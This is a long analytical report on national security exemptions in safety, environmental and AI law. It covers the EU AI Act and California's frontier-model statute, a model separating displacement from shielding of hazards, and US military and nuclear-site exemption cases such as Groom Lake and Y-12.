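# National Security Exemptions in Technology Safety Law and Their Effect on AI Risk

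## What is a national security carve-out, and how could it change where risk lies?

A national security carve-out, or exemption, is a provision that excludes military, defence or national security activity from a law that would otherwise cover it. Carve-outs are common in laws on pollution, workplace safety and data protection, and legislators have also written them into the first laws on artificial intelligence. Some are categorical exclusions, which apply automatically to a whole class of bodies, purposes or activities. Others are waivers, which apply only when a named official grants them, often for a limited time and with a duty to report.

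When armed forces and intelligence agencies are exempt from the general law, they often have a substitute regime, meaning internal directives and inspectors that govern the exempt work in the law's place. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 3* (2026), part of the safety policy for the country's armed forces and defence officials, requires such arrangements wherever safety legislation does not apply. Their outcomes must be "at least as good as those required by UK legislation", so far as is reasonably practicable. A substitute regime may not meet this standard, and outsiders can rarely check when the work is secret.

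Critics of carve-outs fear that dangerous technology will escape control inside defence programmes. Here, defence programmes means work that armed forces, intelligence agencies or nuclear weapons agencies run or commission, including work done by contractors. The fear covers three different claims. Dangerous work might move into defence programmes because of the exemption. It might have been there all along, with nobody correcting its hazards. Or it might be no more dangerous than civilian work, but out of sight. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

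### Kinds of carve-out

Carve-outs are best classified by what triggers them. The simplest kind exempts a particular body. British employers must insure against injury claims from their staff, but the Ministry of Defence is exempt because it is part of the Crown, whether the claimant is a soldier or a civilian clerk. A carve-out may also remove a penalty without removing the duty. The Ministry must comply with the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but its Crown status protects it from prosecution under the Act. If the regulator believes an ordinary employer would have been convicted, it can issue a formal Crown Censure instead. Prosecutors can still charge individual soldiers and officials.

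A national security carve-out can depend on what a system is used for. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, so the exemption can cover a private contractor as well as an army.

Other carve-outs apply to specific activities. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, a British organisation commits an offence when gross failures in its management cause a death. Section 4 exempts the Ministry of Defence for military operations, for preparing and directly supporting them, and for hazardous training that the forces consider necessary to stay effective. The Act still covers a fatal fall in a barracks kitchen.

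A carve-out is a waiver when it depends on an official's decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) explains that American presidents can exempt federal sites from most pollution laws, generally for a year at a time, if they find that this is in the country's "paramount interest". The British equivalent in safety law is the exemption certificate, which the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Annex B* (2026) describes as a last resort. The applicant must name the exact regulation, show that compliance would harm national security or directly compromise operational capability, list its attempts to comply, and supply a cost-benefit analysis if cost is the obstacle. A defence safety regulator reviews the draft. A certificate carries conditions and normally lasts five years at most, and new medical evidence or an accident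 can force a formal review. If the minister refuses a certificate, the activity must stop until it complies or a new application succeeds.

The least conspicuous trigger is a definition, and the clearest example is in the law on frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Several laws identify them by the computing power used in training. The statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, including later fine-tuning. Legislators single these models out because of catastrophic risk, broadly the risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale. California sets a lower threshold than that phrase suggests, requiring a single incident that kills or seriously injures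 more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer's duty to assess catastrophic risk does not cover harm from that activity, even though no clause names the army or the intelligence agencies.

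### The reasons states give, and how far each one reaches

Secrecy is the most familiar reason. An enemy may learn from a published safety assessment what a weapons plant makes and where it is weak. That is a good reason not to publish the assessment, but a much weaker reason not to do one. American environmental law makes this distinction. The Congressional Research Service notes that the courts have rejected any general defence exemption from the duty to prepare an environmental impact statement, but agencies may withhold a classified statement from the public. California has a similar rule for AI developers' documents. A company may redact passages for national security reasons, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as security permits and keep the full text for five years.

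Under this compromise, classification can still prevent a court from reviewing whether an agency has done the assessment at all, leaving nobody outside the agency to enforce the legal duty. Secrecy justifies, at most, withholding the file from the public and restricting inspection to people with security clearance.

A need for speed is a reason to postpone or simplify the usual procedures. A state at war cannot wait two years for a permit. Under American environmental regulations, an agency can act first in an emergency but should consult a federal council about "alternative arrangements". This justification lasts only as long as the emergency, so it cannot support permanently excluding peacetime research with a ten-year schedule.

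Command responsibility is the idea that an officer under fire must be free to risk lives without a judge or inspector second-guessing the order. English law has long protected this freedom through combat immunity, under which people actually engaged in combat are not liable for negligence. In 2013, in a case brought by the families of dead soldiers, the UK Supreme Court read the doctrine narrowly. The Ministry of Defence now tells its staff that the immunity covers "actual or imminent armed conflict" but not failures in earlier planning and preparation. The exemption in the manslaughter statute is broader because it also covers preparation and training. In its explanatory notes, the government defended the exemption by arguing that the military would rarely owe a duty of care in such circumstances anyway. Since the 2013 ruling, that defence looks weaker for preparation than for combat. The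 argument from command responsibility hardly applies to a laboratory or data centre, which is even further removed from the battlefield.

A legislature may also exempt national security work because it lacks the power to regulate it. The European Union's treaties leave national security as the sole responsibility of member states, and the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* cites this as a reason for the Act's exclusion, along with the operational needs of security agencies. For military uses, it adds that international law is the more appropriate framework. The Union's lack of power explains why it has not acted, but does not settle whether anyone should. Member states do have the power, and if one passes no law of its own, the work goes unregulated without the state having decided that it needs no regulation. International law also leaves a gap, because the law of armed conflict mainly governs how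 forces fight and provides much less guidance on accidents during testing.

Taken one at a time, secrecy, urgency and command are each a reason to change a duty for defence work, but not to remove it. *National Security Carve-Outs Undermine AI Regulations*, a Just Security article by two participants in a US Senate forum on AI and national security, takes a similar position. It objects to a "two-tiered approach" in American federal AI policy and asks for the same baseline standards everywhere, with narrow and transparent modifications where a specific security need justifies them. A defence official could fairly reply that the three reasons apply together, because an urgent, secret programme must find cleared inspectors, who are scarce, and every assessment it writes is another document that could leak. These are practical burdens, though, and the British certificate procedure shows that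 a ministry can address them case by case.

### Displacement, relabelling and shielding

Displacement occurs when an activity moves from a regulated body or legal route to an exempt one because of the exemption. It has rarely been measured well, and one of the clearest measurements comes from outside defence. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, and most of the affected plants recycled car batteries and similar lead-acid batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found that airborne lead then fell sharply near the American plants. Exports of used batteries to Mexico rose markedly, and output at Mexican recycling plants grew relative to comparable industries. Birth outcomes within two miles of the Mexican plants worsened compared with areas slightly farther away, and more babies had low birth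 weights, according to NBER's summary, *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021).

The case is persuasive because the researchers could see every step: a dated change in the rules, a fall on the regulated side of the border, a rise on the other side, and batteries crossing between them. If any step had been missing, other explanations would have been possible. For example, if Mexican output had grown without a rise in imported batteries, local demand might have been the cause. In a note on Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen's project, the research team wrote that despite widespread concern, there had been little evidence until then of such displacement from rich to poorer countries. We can't assume that stricter rules in one place, or an exemption, will send work elsewhere.

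Relabelling means describing an activity as defence or national security work so that it qualifies for a carve-out, without changing the activity. It can look the same as displacement in aggregate figures, because the regulated total falls and the exempt total rises. Telling the two apart requires following individual projects. Relabelling is the more likely explanation if a project keeps the same site, staff and design but its legal description changes just as a rule starts to affect it.

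Italy's plan for a suspension bridge between Sicily and the mainland is a partial example. The state company in charge approved a final design in 2011. In November 2024 the environment ministry's technical commission gave a negative opinion on the bridge's effects on three protected nature sites, but in April 2025 the cabinet declared that public health and public safety required the bridge. *Il controllo preventivo di legittimità sul progetto del ponte sullo Stretto* (Romana, 2025) explains that the choice of grounds mattered because, where a site holds priority habitats or species, EU law lets a government invoke health, safety or major environmental benefits on its own authority, but requires it to ask for the European Commission's opinion before invoking other public interests.

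The cabinet's supporting report pointed to the movement of NATO and EU forces. *Between defence and environmental protection* (Eunews, 2025) found no NATO document that mentioned the bridge, and no Commission action plan with the date the report cited. In the autumn, Italy's Court of Auditors refused to approve the project. It held that the claimed reasons "are not validated by technical bodies", as quoted in *Italy's Sicily bridge could breach EU rules, court warns* (AFP, 2025).

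The timing fits relabelling well but does not prove it. The bridge company, Stretto di Messina, maintains that it designed the bridge for both civil and military traffic and has complied with every rule, so the defence label could be both convenient and accurate. The government also hoped to count the cost towards its NATO spending commitment, a motive for the label that is unrelated to wildlife. The court's objection concerned evidence and procedure, and the cabinet has since adopted a new resolution on the overriding reasons, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Bridge over the Strait*. The episode is also only a partial example because the legal ground was "public safety", a wider category than defence. Italy has since created a narrower exemption. Eunews found that a 2025 law lets projects labelled "National Defence projects" skip environmental assessment altogether if the assessment could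 compromise them.

Shielding is the effect of a carve-out on work that the exempt body would have done anyway. People discover hazards later, managers correct fewer of them, or outsiders never learn of them. The work stays in the same place and keeps the same description, so figures on the location of activity cannot detect shielding. Detecting it requires comparing how long leaks go unnoticed and what share of known faults get repaired in similar work inside and outside the exemption. A gap that opens when an exemption begins, or closes when it ends, would be strong evidence of shielding.

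Shielding also makes safety records less reliable, because a body that looks less hard for faults will record fewer. A clean record at an exempt site may reflect good practice or poor inspection, and only an independent measurement, such as soil samples or an outside audit, can show which. Secrecy does not prove danger either. Contributors to Just Security complained that little public information existed about security agencies' AI systems. If they are right, the public cannot tell whether the hazard from those systems is high or low.

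Which of these effects to expect depends partly on whether a carve-out exempts a body or a purpose. Exempting a body gives people a reason to transfer work to it, which takes contracts, buildings and staff. Exempting a purpose can reward them for just adding a paragraph to a project description. Either kind of exemption can lead to shielding, even if no one responds to the incentive.

### A model of volume and hazard

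A small model keeps the claims apart. Take some hazardous activity, count it in units such as laboratory-years, and let the hazard be the expected harm per unit. Total expected harm is then

H = A_r × h_r + A_e × h_e

where A is the amount of activity, h the hazard per unit, and the letters r and e mark the regulated and the exempt setting. Suppose that an exemption causes m units to move from the regulated setting to the exempt one, and raises the exempt setting's hazard by d per unit. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives the change:

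ΔH = m × (h_e + d − h_r) + A_e × d

The term with m measures the effect of displacement. It is positive only if the exempt setting, after the change, is more dangerous than the regulated one. The term A_e × d measures the effect of shielding on work that was already in the exempt setting. Relabelled work fits neither term exactly. Its staff and equipment are the same as before, so its hazard starts at h_r and rises only by the amount that the lapsed duties had reduced it.

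The following numbers are invented, and harm is measured in expected injuries per year. Before the exemption, civilian laboratories in each country do 100 units of work and defence laboratories do 40.

| | Civilian work × hazard | Defence work × hazard | Total expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A, before | 100 × 2 | 40 × 3 | 320 |
| Country A, after | 100 × 2 | 40 × 5 | 400 |
| Country B, before | 100 × 2 | 40 × 1 | 240 |
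| Country B, after | 70 × 2 | 70 × 1 | 210 |

In country A, no projects move, but expected harm rises by a quarter because inspectors stop visiting the defence laboratories and faults go unrepaired. An investigator who looked only for projects that moved would wrongly conclude that the exemption had no effect. In country B, the displacement is large but improves safety, because 30 units move to defence laboratories with better containment and stricter discipline. Expected harm falls by 30 injuries.

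Country B's gain is fragile, however. Suppose the exemption also makes its defence laboratories slightly less careful, so that their hazard per unit rises from 1 to 1 + d. The change in harm is then 70 × d − 30, which reaches zero when d is about 0.43. At that point the whole benefit is gone, although the defence laboratories are still safer than the civilian ones. A defender of an exemption must therefore show both that the exempt setting is the safer of the two and that the exemption leaves it nearly as safe as it was.

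The model treats all units alike, but the projects with the most to gain from leaving a regulated setting are likely to be the riskiest in it. Their departure would lower the average risk among the remaining civilian projects even if no one had become more careful. The model also omits work that nobody would do without an exemption, which may add harm without reducing it elsewhere. Finally, it counts only harm and leaves out the benefits a state seeks when it exempts its army.

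Many disputes about military AI are fundamentally about one of these quantities. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined alternatives, which speeds military adoption but lowers safety thresholds. This claim is about hazard per unit, so it could be right even if no AI project ever moved from a civilian to a defence setting.

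For catastrophic risk, hazard per unit is also very hard to observe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an activity has a 1 in 10,000 chance per laboratory-year of killing 100,000 people. Its expected toll is ten deaths per laboratory-year, yet there is about a 90% chance that a thousand laboratory-years would pass without a catastrophe. An exempt programme would therefore probably have a long record without a catastrophe whether or not it was safe. Its hazard has to be estimated from near misses and audits of safeguards instead, and those are the records that exempt bodies are most likely to withhold.

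### The selection problem

Militaries handle explosives, warships, reactors and dangerous chemicals because their work requires it, and they would do so under even the strictest law. A concentration of hazards at military sites therefore does not show that exemptions put the hazards there or made them worse.

In Britain, for example, the main workplace safety law applies to the armed forces, and the defence secretary can claim a national security exemption from some requirements but rarely does, according to HSE's *Applying health and safety legislation to the Ministry of Defence and cadets*, guidance from the country's safety regulator. Yet dangerous work is still concentrated in defence, which has enough of it to need eight internal regulators, including one for nuclear activities, one for munitions and explosives, and one for military aviation.

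Risk can also lead to carve-outs, since legislators often exempt an activity because it is dangerous. The British manslaughter statute, for example, explicitly exempts training "of a hazardous nature". Anyone who compares exempt with non-exempt activities will therefore find the exempt ones more dangerous, but that difference existed before the law passed.

The remedy is to compare similar cases, or the same case before and after a change. The battery study did both, comparing recyclers with similar industries and nearby homes with homes slightly farther away. Defence offers fewer such comparisons. Military pathogen laboratories have civilian counterparts, and naval reactors do to some extent, but nuclear warhead plants have none. Where a legislature adds or repeals an exemption years after the work began, researchers can compare the periods before and after. Waivers also help, because each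 one records a date, a named activity and usually an expiry, so researchers can compare the same site with and without the waiver. Several of the new AI laws have had a categorical exclusion from the start, which provides no such record and no earlier period for comparison.

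## What happened at military and nuclear weapons sites exempt from environmental law?

Congress has changed the environmental rules for military sites several times since 1970, which allows before-and-after comparisons that most AI laws do not. Before 1970, the Clean Air Act encouraged federal agencies to control their pollution but did not require them to. The main obstacle to a stronger rule was sovereign immunity, the principle that nobody can regulate, sue or fine a government without its consent. Breen (1985), a former legal adviser to the US Army, recalls that the District of Columbia could do almost nothing to clean up the federal power plant that lit Congress's offices.

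Congress removed this immunity one statute at a time, and agencies fought over what remained. In the 1970s Kentucky told Fort Knox, Fort Campbell and other federal sites to obtain air pollution permits, as any factory had to. The agencies refused, arguing that the law required them to meet emission limits but not to follow procedures such as obtaining permits. The Supreme Court agreed in 1976, and Congress rewrote the law to cover procedures as well. Attorneys general from eight states (2002) described this history to a congressional committee as part of a long pattern of federal resistance to environmental regulation.

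### Presidential waivers

The main pollution statutes now bind federal facilities to the same extent as private ones, and each allows a waiver on its own terms.

| Statute | Who grants the waiver | Test | Longest term before renewal | Report to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | President | "Paramount interest" of the country; for hazardous pollutants, national security and no available technology | 1 year; 2 for hazardous pollutants | Each January, with reasons |
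| Clean Water Act, Safe Drinking Water Act, Noise Control Act, and the hazardous waste law (Resource Conservation and Recovery Act) | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year | Each January, with reasons |
| Superfund law, on cleaning up contaminated sites | President | National security | 1 year | Within 30 days |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | Secretary of Defense, after consulting other departments | Necessary for national defence | 2 years | Within 30 days |

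According to the Congressional Research Service, a president cannot use the Clean Water Act's waiver to lift the standards for toxic pollutants or for new sources of pollution. The air and water laws also give the president a broader power to exempt whole classes of "uniquely military" equipment, such as weapons and aircraft, but the president must reconsider these exemptions every three years. None of the statutes gives criteria for deciding what the paramount interest is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008), so the decision is left to the president's judgment.

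Presidents have seldom used these powers. *President Trump OKs supersonic jets over Owyhee desert* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports fewer than a dozen uses of the Clean Water Act exemption in modern history. In 1980 President Carter exempted Fort Allen, a base in Puerto Rico, from the hazardous waste law and other environmental statutes so that his government could house refugees there. As of 2002, the state attorneys general knew of no president who had waived the clean air, hazardous waste or Superfund laws for military readiness.

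### Groom Lake

The best-documented waiver concerns a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada. In 1994 former workers and the widow of another sued the Air Force, alleging that it had broken the hazardous waste law at the site, which they called Area 51. They asked the court to stop it from burning hazardous waste there. A parallel suit accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the site and publish the results. Judge Rymer's opinion in *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) describes what followed.

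The EPA inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, after the workers had sued. The Air Force inventoried its waste, and the two agencies signed an agreement on future compliance. Nevada officials with security clearance could read the inspection report, but the hazardous waste law also requires publication, and the trial judge found that it makes no exception for classified documents. The judge gave the EPA time to obtain a presidential waiver, which President Clinton signed in September 1995.

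Clinton's waiver, published in the Federal Register as *Presidential Determination on Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location* (1995), exempted the site only from requirements to disclose classified information to unauthorised people. The rules on storing, treating and disposing of waste stayed in force. The White House (1998) reported to Congress that the waiver was meant to remove uncertainty created by the trial judge's ruling. Clinton renewed it each year, and President Bush did the same. The White House (2003) again left every other legal requirement at the site in place.

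The workers lost their case against the Air Force for a different reason. The Secretary of the Air Force invoked the state secrets privilege, a court-made rule that lets the government withhold military secrets from a trial. She claimed it for ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The Air Force argued that an enemy could piece together a secret from harmless-looking facts, so it would not confirm whether hazardous waste existed at the site. After reading classified statements in private, the appeal judges agreed and upheld the dismissal.

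The judges also held that the statutory waiver does not replace the privilege. Congress had attached an expiry date and a reporting duty to the waiver, but the privilege has neither, so an agency could obtain much of the secrecy it wanted without following the procedure Congress had written.

Groom Lake is good evidence of one kind of shielding, since the inspection the workers sought took place only after they sued. Rymer treated the inspection as a sign that the EPA had learned its lesson. The public still did not know whether the Air Force had burned hazardous waste illegally, or whether doing so had harmed anyone.

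### A waiver for fighter training

In April 2026, President Trump's *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations* (2026) exempted training flights in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from most water pollution requirements for a year. The standards for toxic pollutants and new sources still apply, as the statute requires. The White House justified the waiver in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) as removing obstacles to training critical for combat readiness.

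The Oregon Natural Desert Association, a conservation group, had sued the Air Force in 2023, arguing that it needed a permit because its flares and chaff (aluminium-coated fibres that pilots release to confuse radar) ended up in waterways. According to Ehrlich, the group said the metals were toxic to native trout, while federal reviews had predicted only minuscule residues. According to the Justice Department's *Challenge Dropped to Air Force’s Fighter Jet Training Operations in Eastern Oregon* (2026), the association dropped the suit within weeks of the waiver, so no court ruled on the dispute.

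Military aircraft had trained in the area since 1942, so the waiver's main effect was to end an outside challenge to work already under way. Similarly, at Groom Lake, the president stepped in only when a lawsuit threatened to force the agency to act, because an agency had little need for a waiver until someone sued it.

### The weapons plants that regulated themselves

The nuclear weapons complex operated for decades without waivers. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission and later the Department of Energy wrote their own safety rules for the plants, which contractors ran. The hazardous waste law Congress passed in 1976 included a clause excluding activities under the Atomic Energy Act where the two laws were inconsistent. The department read this clause as an exemption for its weapons plants.

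The test case concerned Y-12, a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that made nuclear weapons components in about 260 buildings. In May 1983 the Department of Energy admitted that roughly two million pounds of mercury had escaped from the plant between 1950 and 1977. Two environmental groups sued, and Tennessee joined them. Judge Taylor's opinion in *Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation, Inc. v. Hodel* (1984) describes leaks and discharges containing mercury, chromium, cadmium and other pollutants into groundwater and streams. The plant's 1974 water permit covered four discharge points, but more than 200 pipes emptied into a single creek without a permit.

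The department argued that the hazardous waste law did not apply because states had no power to regulate its activities, it had its own authority to set safety standards, and compliance would reveal nuclear secrets. Judge Taylor rejected all three arguments. Y-12 was already subject to state rules under other environmental laws, and the department's power to write its own standards was not exclusive. The department had offered no evidence that compliance would expose secrets, and it could have asked the president for a waiver if it had a real conflict, but it had apparently never done so. Taylor concluded that the hazardous waste law covered everything at the plant except nuclear and radioactive materials.

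National security could not exempt Y-12 from the law without a waiver, so Taylor ordered the department to apply for permits. But he imposed no fine or injunction, partly because the plant was essential to nuclear defence and partly because the department had agreed to reduce the damage.

The Justice Department had taken a middle position while the case was pending. In *Application of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act*, an opinion on the dispute between the Energy Department and the EPA, it accepted that the hazardous waste law applied in part. It said the Energy Department was exempt from particular rules that would reveal restricted data or prevent it from carrying out its nuclear work. It also said states could not veto the plants by refusing permits or seeking certain injunctions.

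Much of the waste was both radioactive and chemically hazardous. A 1987 rule placed the chemical component under the hazardous waste law and left the radioactive component to the Atomic Energy Act, according to *Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities Now Subject to RCRA* (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News). Disputes over classification continued, including at Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads. The Sierra Club asked a court to declare that residues stored there and mixed with plutonium were hazardous waste, and the answer would determine which rules governed them (*Sierra Club v. U.S. Dept. of Energy*, Babcock, 1990).

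In June 1989, FBI and EPA agents raided Rocky Flats, a secret nuclear weapons plant, to search for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell, the company that ran the plant, pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The case showed that prosecutors could charge a contractor even though the Department of Energy, which owned the plant, was still immune from many penalties. Congress had set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to advise on safety at nuclear weapons plants.

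### What happened when fines became possible

In April 1992 the Supreme Court decided *Department of Energy v. Ohio*, a case about the government's uranium-processing plant at Fernald. It held that states could not fine federal agencies for past violations of the hazardous waste or clean water laws, because Congress had not clearly consented to such fines. That October, Congress passed the Federal Facility Compliance Act, which exposed federal agencies to the same hazardous waste fines as private companies and let the EPA issue orders against them, but it left the Clean Water Act unchanged.

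Federal facilities therefore faced fines under the hazardous waste law but not under the Clean Water Act. According to the state attorneys general, the share complying with the hazardous waste law rose from 55.4% in fiscal year 1993 to 93.6% in 2000. The share complying with the Clean Water Act fell from 94.2% in 1993 to 61.5% in 1998, then partly recovered. The Defense Department's Clean Water Act record was slightly worse than the federal average.

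These figures are the closest the record comes to a direct measurement of shielding. The same government, with broadly the same managers and budgets, improved its compliance where states could fine it and got worse where they could not. The comparison is weakened by its source, because the attorneys general were arguing against wider military exemptions, and they gave no figures for private companies over the same years. The starting points also differed. Compliance at 55% had plenty of room to improve, while at 94% any large change had to be a decline.

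The gap had still not closed by fiscal year 2002, when water compliance was nearly 30 percent below its 1993 level, according to Siegel (2004), the director of a group that monitors military cleanups. He cited a trade publication's suggestion that fewer inspections, as well as regulators' inability to issue fines, might be responsible. He also described how immunity could lead to unintended pollution. Base managers compete for money, and they have more trouble winning funds for a new treatment plant when no regulator can impose a penalty for going without one.

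### Comparing public and private polluters

Federal sites were already complying with pollution rules less often than non-federal plants before 1992. *Water Pollution* (1988), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, examined the 150 federal facilities with major water discharge permits, most of which treated industrial waste. In an average quarter of fiscal years 1986 and 1987, 20% of them failed to meet priority requirements, twice the rate at non-federal industrial plants. More than 40% of the violators were out of compliance for at least a year. The Navy and the Department of Energy had the highest rates of noncompliance.

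The auditors found that slow federal budgeting and purchasing, which officials blamed, explained only some of the cases. At seven facilities they studied closely, only about 15% of the corrective work needed funds that took a long time to approve. They concluded that managers had given compliance a low priority, and that enforcement raised it. Yet regulators took timely action in only 8 of the 46 cases that required it. In 31 cases they were late, and the auditors could not classify the other seven. The EPA's position was weak partly because the Justice Department held that one executive agency could not sue another, so the EPA had to negotiate compliance agreements with the polluters instead.

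The comparison does not show how much of the gap came from weak enforcement, because a naval shipyard and a paper mill have different waste to treat. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared more similar facilities. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Their statistical models adjusted for factors such as earlier violations, a utility's water source and the surrounding population.

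Public power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to be breaking air pollution rules, relative to the average, and about 20% more likely to have serious violations. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations and 29% more monitoring violations than private ones. Regulators were about 20% less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the rules. Differences in other penalties were smaller and could have been due to chance.

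Konisky and Teodoro attribute the pattern to politics. A private company can often pass the cost of compliance on to customers, while a public manager must ask politicians for money. A fine on a public body also falls on the taxpayers whom the regulator is supposed to protect, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the Navy. The theory fits military sites well, but the data contain few of them, since only 64 of the 4,111 power plants and hospitals were federal. The difference in air violations was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers included every type of large polluter.

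Their gaps are much smaller than the twofold difference that GAO found in the 1980s. The two studies cover different laws and periods, so the contrast is only suggestive. It fits the idea that the military's poor record came partly from government ownership in general, partly from the harder work at its sites, and partly from federal agencies' special immunity. Direct evidence about bases today is thinner. *Clean Water Act environmental compliance program review of ten air force bases*, a 2024 thesis, examined permits and records at ten bases and surveyed 25. It found systemic risks in how they managed permits and data, but bases with such problems are not necessarily worse than comparable private sites.

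### The military's requests for wider exemptions

In 2002, the Defense Department began asking Congress for broader exemptions from six laws. It argued that it ran too many exercises at hundreds of installations for case-by-case waivers to be practical, and that a one-year limit did not suit training that continued indefinitely.

Congress granted three of the requests, all concerning wildlife, and the Congressional Research Service describes the conditions. An exemption from the Migratory Bird Treaty Act lets training kill birds incidentally, but the armed forces must take steps to limit significant harm to a species, and the Secretary of the Interior can withdraw permission for an activity. The government can leave military land out of an endangered species' protected habitat if the base has a management plan that benefits that species. The Secretary of Defense used the broadest exemption,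 from the Marine Mammal Protection Act, in 2006 and 2007 so that the Navy could train with sonar that critics said harmed whales and other marine mammals.

The other three requests concerned air pollution, hazardous waste and the cleanup of contaminated land. The department repeated them in its proposals through fiscal year 2008, but Congress enacted none of them. Opponents feared for the health of people living near military sites. One proposal would have exempted munitions on active ranges from the hazardous waste and Superfund laws. A 1997 EPA rule already provided a narrower exemption, under which a fired shell does not count as waste until someone removes it from where it landed.

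The department struggled to show that environmental law had damaged readiness. Its main argument on hazardous waste rested on a single lawsuit in Alaska, according to the state attorneys general. On air pollution, it cited "near misses", conflicts that regulators and the military had resolved. Congress's auditors examined the question in 2002, 2003 and 2008 and found that environmental rules had led commanders to cancel, delay or change some exercises, but that readiness data did not show an overall effect.

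This was weak support for the exemptions, though it did not prove that the rules were harmless to training, because a unit can report that it is ready even if it has had to train less realistically. There was also little evidence that the exemptions had caused damage. In 2008 the auditors found no case in which the bird or habitat exemptions had harmed the environment, and the effects of the marine mammal exemption were still unclear.

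### How much of the contamination came from the exemptions

Official figures for military contamination are large, but they measure different things. In 2002 the Superfund priority list included 165 federal facilities, and 129 of them, or 78%, belonged to the Defense Department. The full list had about 1,200 sites, so the department's share of it was roughly a tenth. The department also counted over 28,500 potentially contaminated sites across the country. A single base can contain many of these, and some turn out to need no cleanup.

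Costs are even harder to estimate. By the end of fiscal year 2001, the Defense Department had spent almost $25 billion on cleanup. It expected to need another $14 billion at active and closing bases and $19 billion at former ones. Estimates for unexploded ordnance ranged from $14 billion to over $100 billion because the department knew little about what was in the ground. In its accounts for the early 2020s, the Energy Department estimated its future cleanup costs at more than $500 billion, mostly for the legacy of nuclear weapons production. That estimate can rise when engineers revise a plan, even if nobody has created new waste.

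Exemptions cannot have caused all of this damage. Y-12 lost its mercury between 1950 and 1977, mostly before the hazardous waste law existed, and private companies were also dumping waste legally at the time. Any army that trains with explosives will also leave some of them in the soil. At a military reservation on Cape Cod, decades of live firing contaminated the area's only source of drinking water, and the town of Bourne had to close half its wells. Most of the cleanup bill is probably explained by the nature of the work and by how much of it was done before modern pollution law.

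Shielding military and nuclear sites from environmental law made the damage worse and prolonged it. The clearest evidence comes from former military land that the Army Corps of Engineers had decided needed no further cleanup. State attorneys general reported that six states rechecked 66 of these sites and concluded that 32 did need cleanup. The problems included unexploded ordnance, leaking fuel tanks and polluted groundwater. The states may have picked the most suspicious sites, so the rate elsewhere could be lower. Even so, they found hazards that the Corps had missed or discounted. Together with the unpermitted pipes at Y-12 and the change in compliance after 1992, these findings are strong evidence that weak outside enforcement allowed faults to persist.

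There is little sign that polluting work was moved to these sites to avoid environmental law. Most of the weapons plants, ranges and air bases are older than the laws they later sought relief from, and the government chose their locations for military reasons such as secrecy, space or access to power. None of the court cases or audits describes a company moving a polluting process onto a federal site to avoid the rules. Relabelling was a minor issue, limited to arguments over whether plutonium residues were waste or whether a fired shell had been thrown away. Those arguments changed which rules applied to material already on the sites.

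### Defence exemptions in the European Union

European environmental law leaves more of the decision to national governments. The directive on environmental impact assessment lets a member state decide case by case to exempt a project whose sole purpose is defence, if it believes an assessment would harm that purpose. Italy's 2025 exemption for "National Defence projects" has a similar structure. REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, lets member states exempt certain substances in specific cases where defence requires it. Other exemptions are categorical. For example, the directive on major industrial accidents does not apply to military establishments at all.

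Unlike the American waivers, these provisions have no fixed expiry date and require no yearly report to the legislature explaining each exemption. Researchers therefore have no central list they can use to count how often governments use them. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the defence exemptions in chemicals law as part of a package to speed up rearmament. It also proposed that authorities decide on permits for defence projects within 60 days, which would keep the permit requirement but give officials less time to examine each project.

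## Do civilian projects move into national security exemptions when they can?

Since 2025, the Trump administration has offered security exemptions, or routes around the civilian regulator, to industrial polluters, nuclear reactor developers and oil companies in the Gulf of Mexico. These three cases are a more direct test of whether private companies will seek an exemption than the military sites in the environmental record. Those sites provide little evidence on the question because they were already doing government work before they were exempted.

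### Toxic air pollution

The Clean Air Act limits emissions of hazardous pollutants such as mercury and ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Under section 112(i)(4), a president can exempt any plant, public or private, from one of these limits for up to two years at a time. The president must determine that the technology to meet the limit is "not available" and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. No president had used this power before 2025, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an article by a lawyer for NRDC, an environmental group challenging the exemptions in court.

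In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to apply for exemptions by email. Hundreds wrote in during the roughly three weeks allowed, Truthout (2026) reports. Trump signed seven proclamations that year, exempting about 180 plants in six industries, according to NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters*. He added 20 chemical plants in July 2026.

| Industry | Plants exempted | Share of the industry |
|---|---|---|
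| Coal-fired power | 71 | About a third |
| Chemical manufacturing | 50 in 2025, 20 more in 2026 | Nearly a quarter before the 2026 additions |
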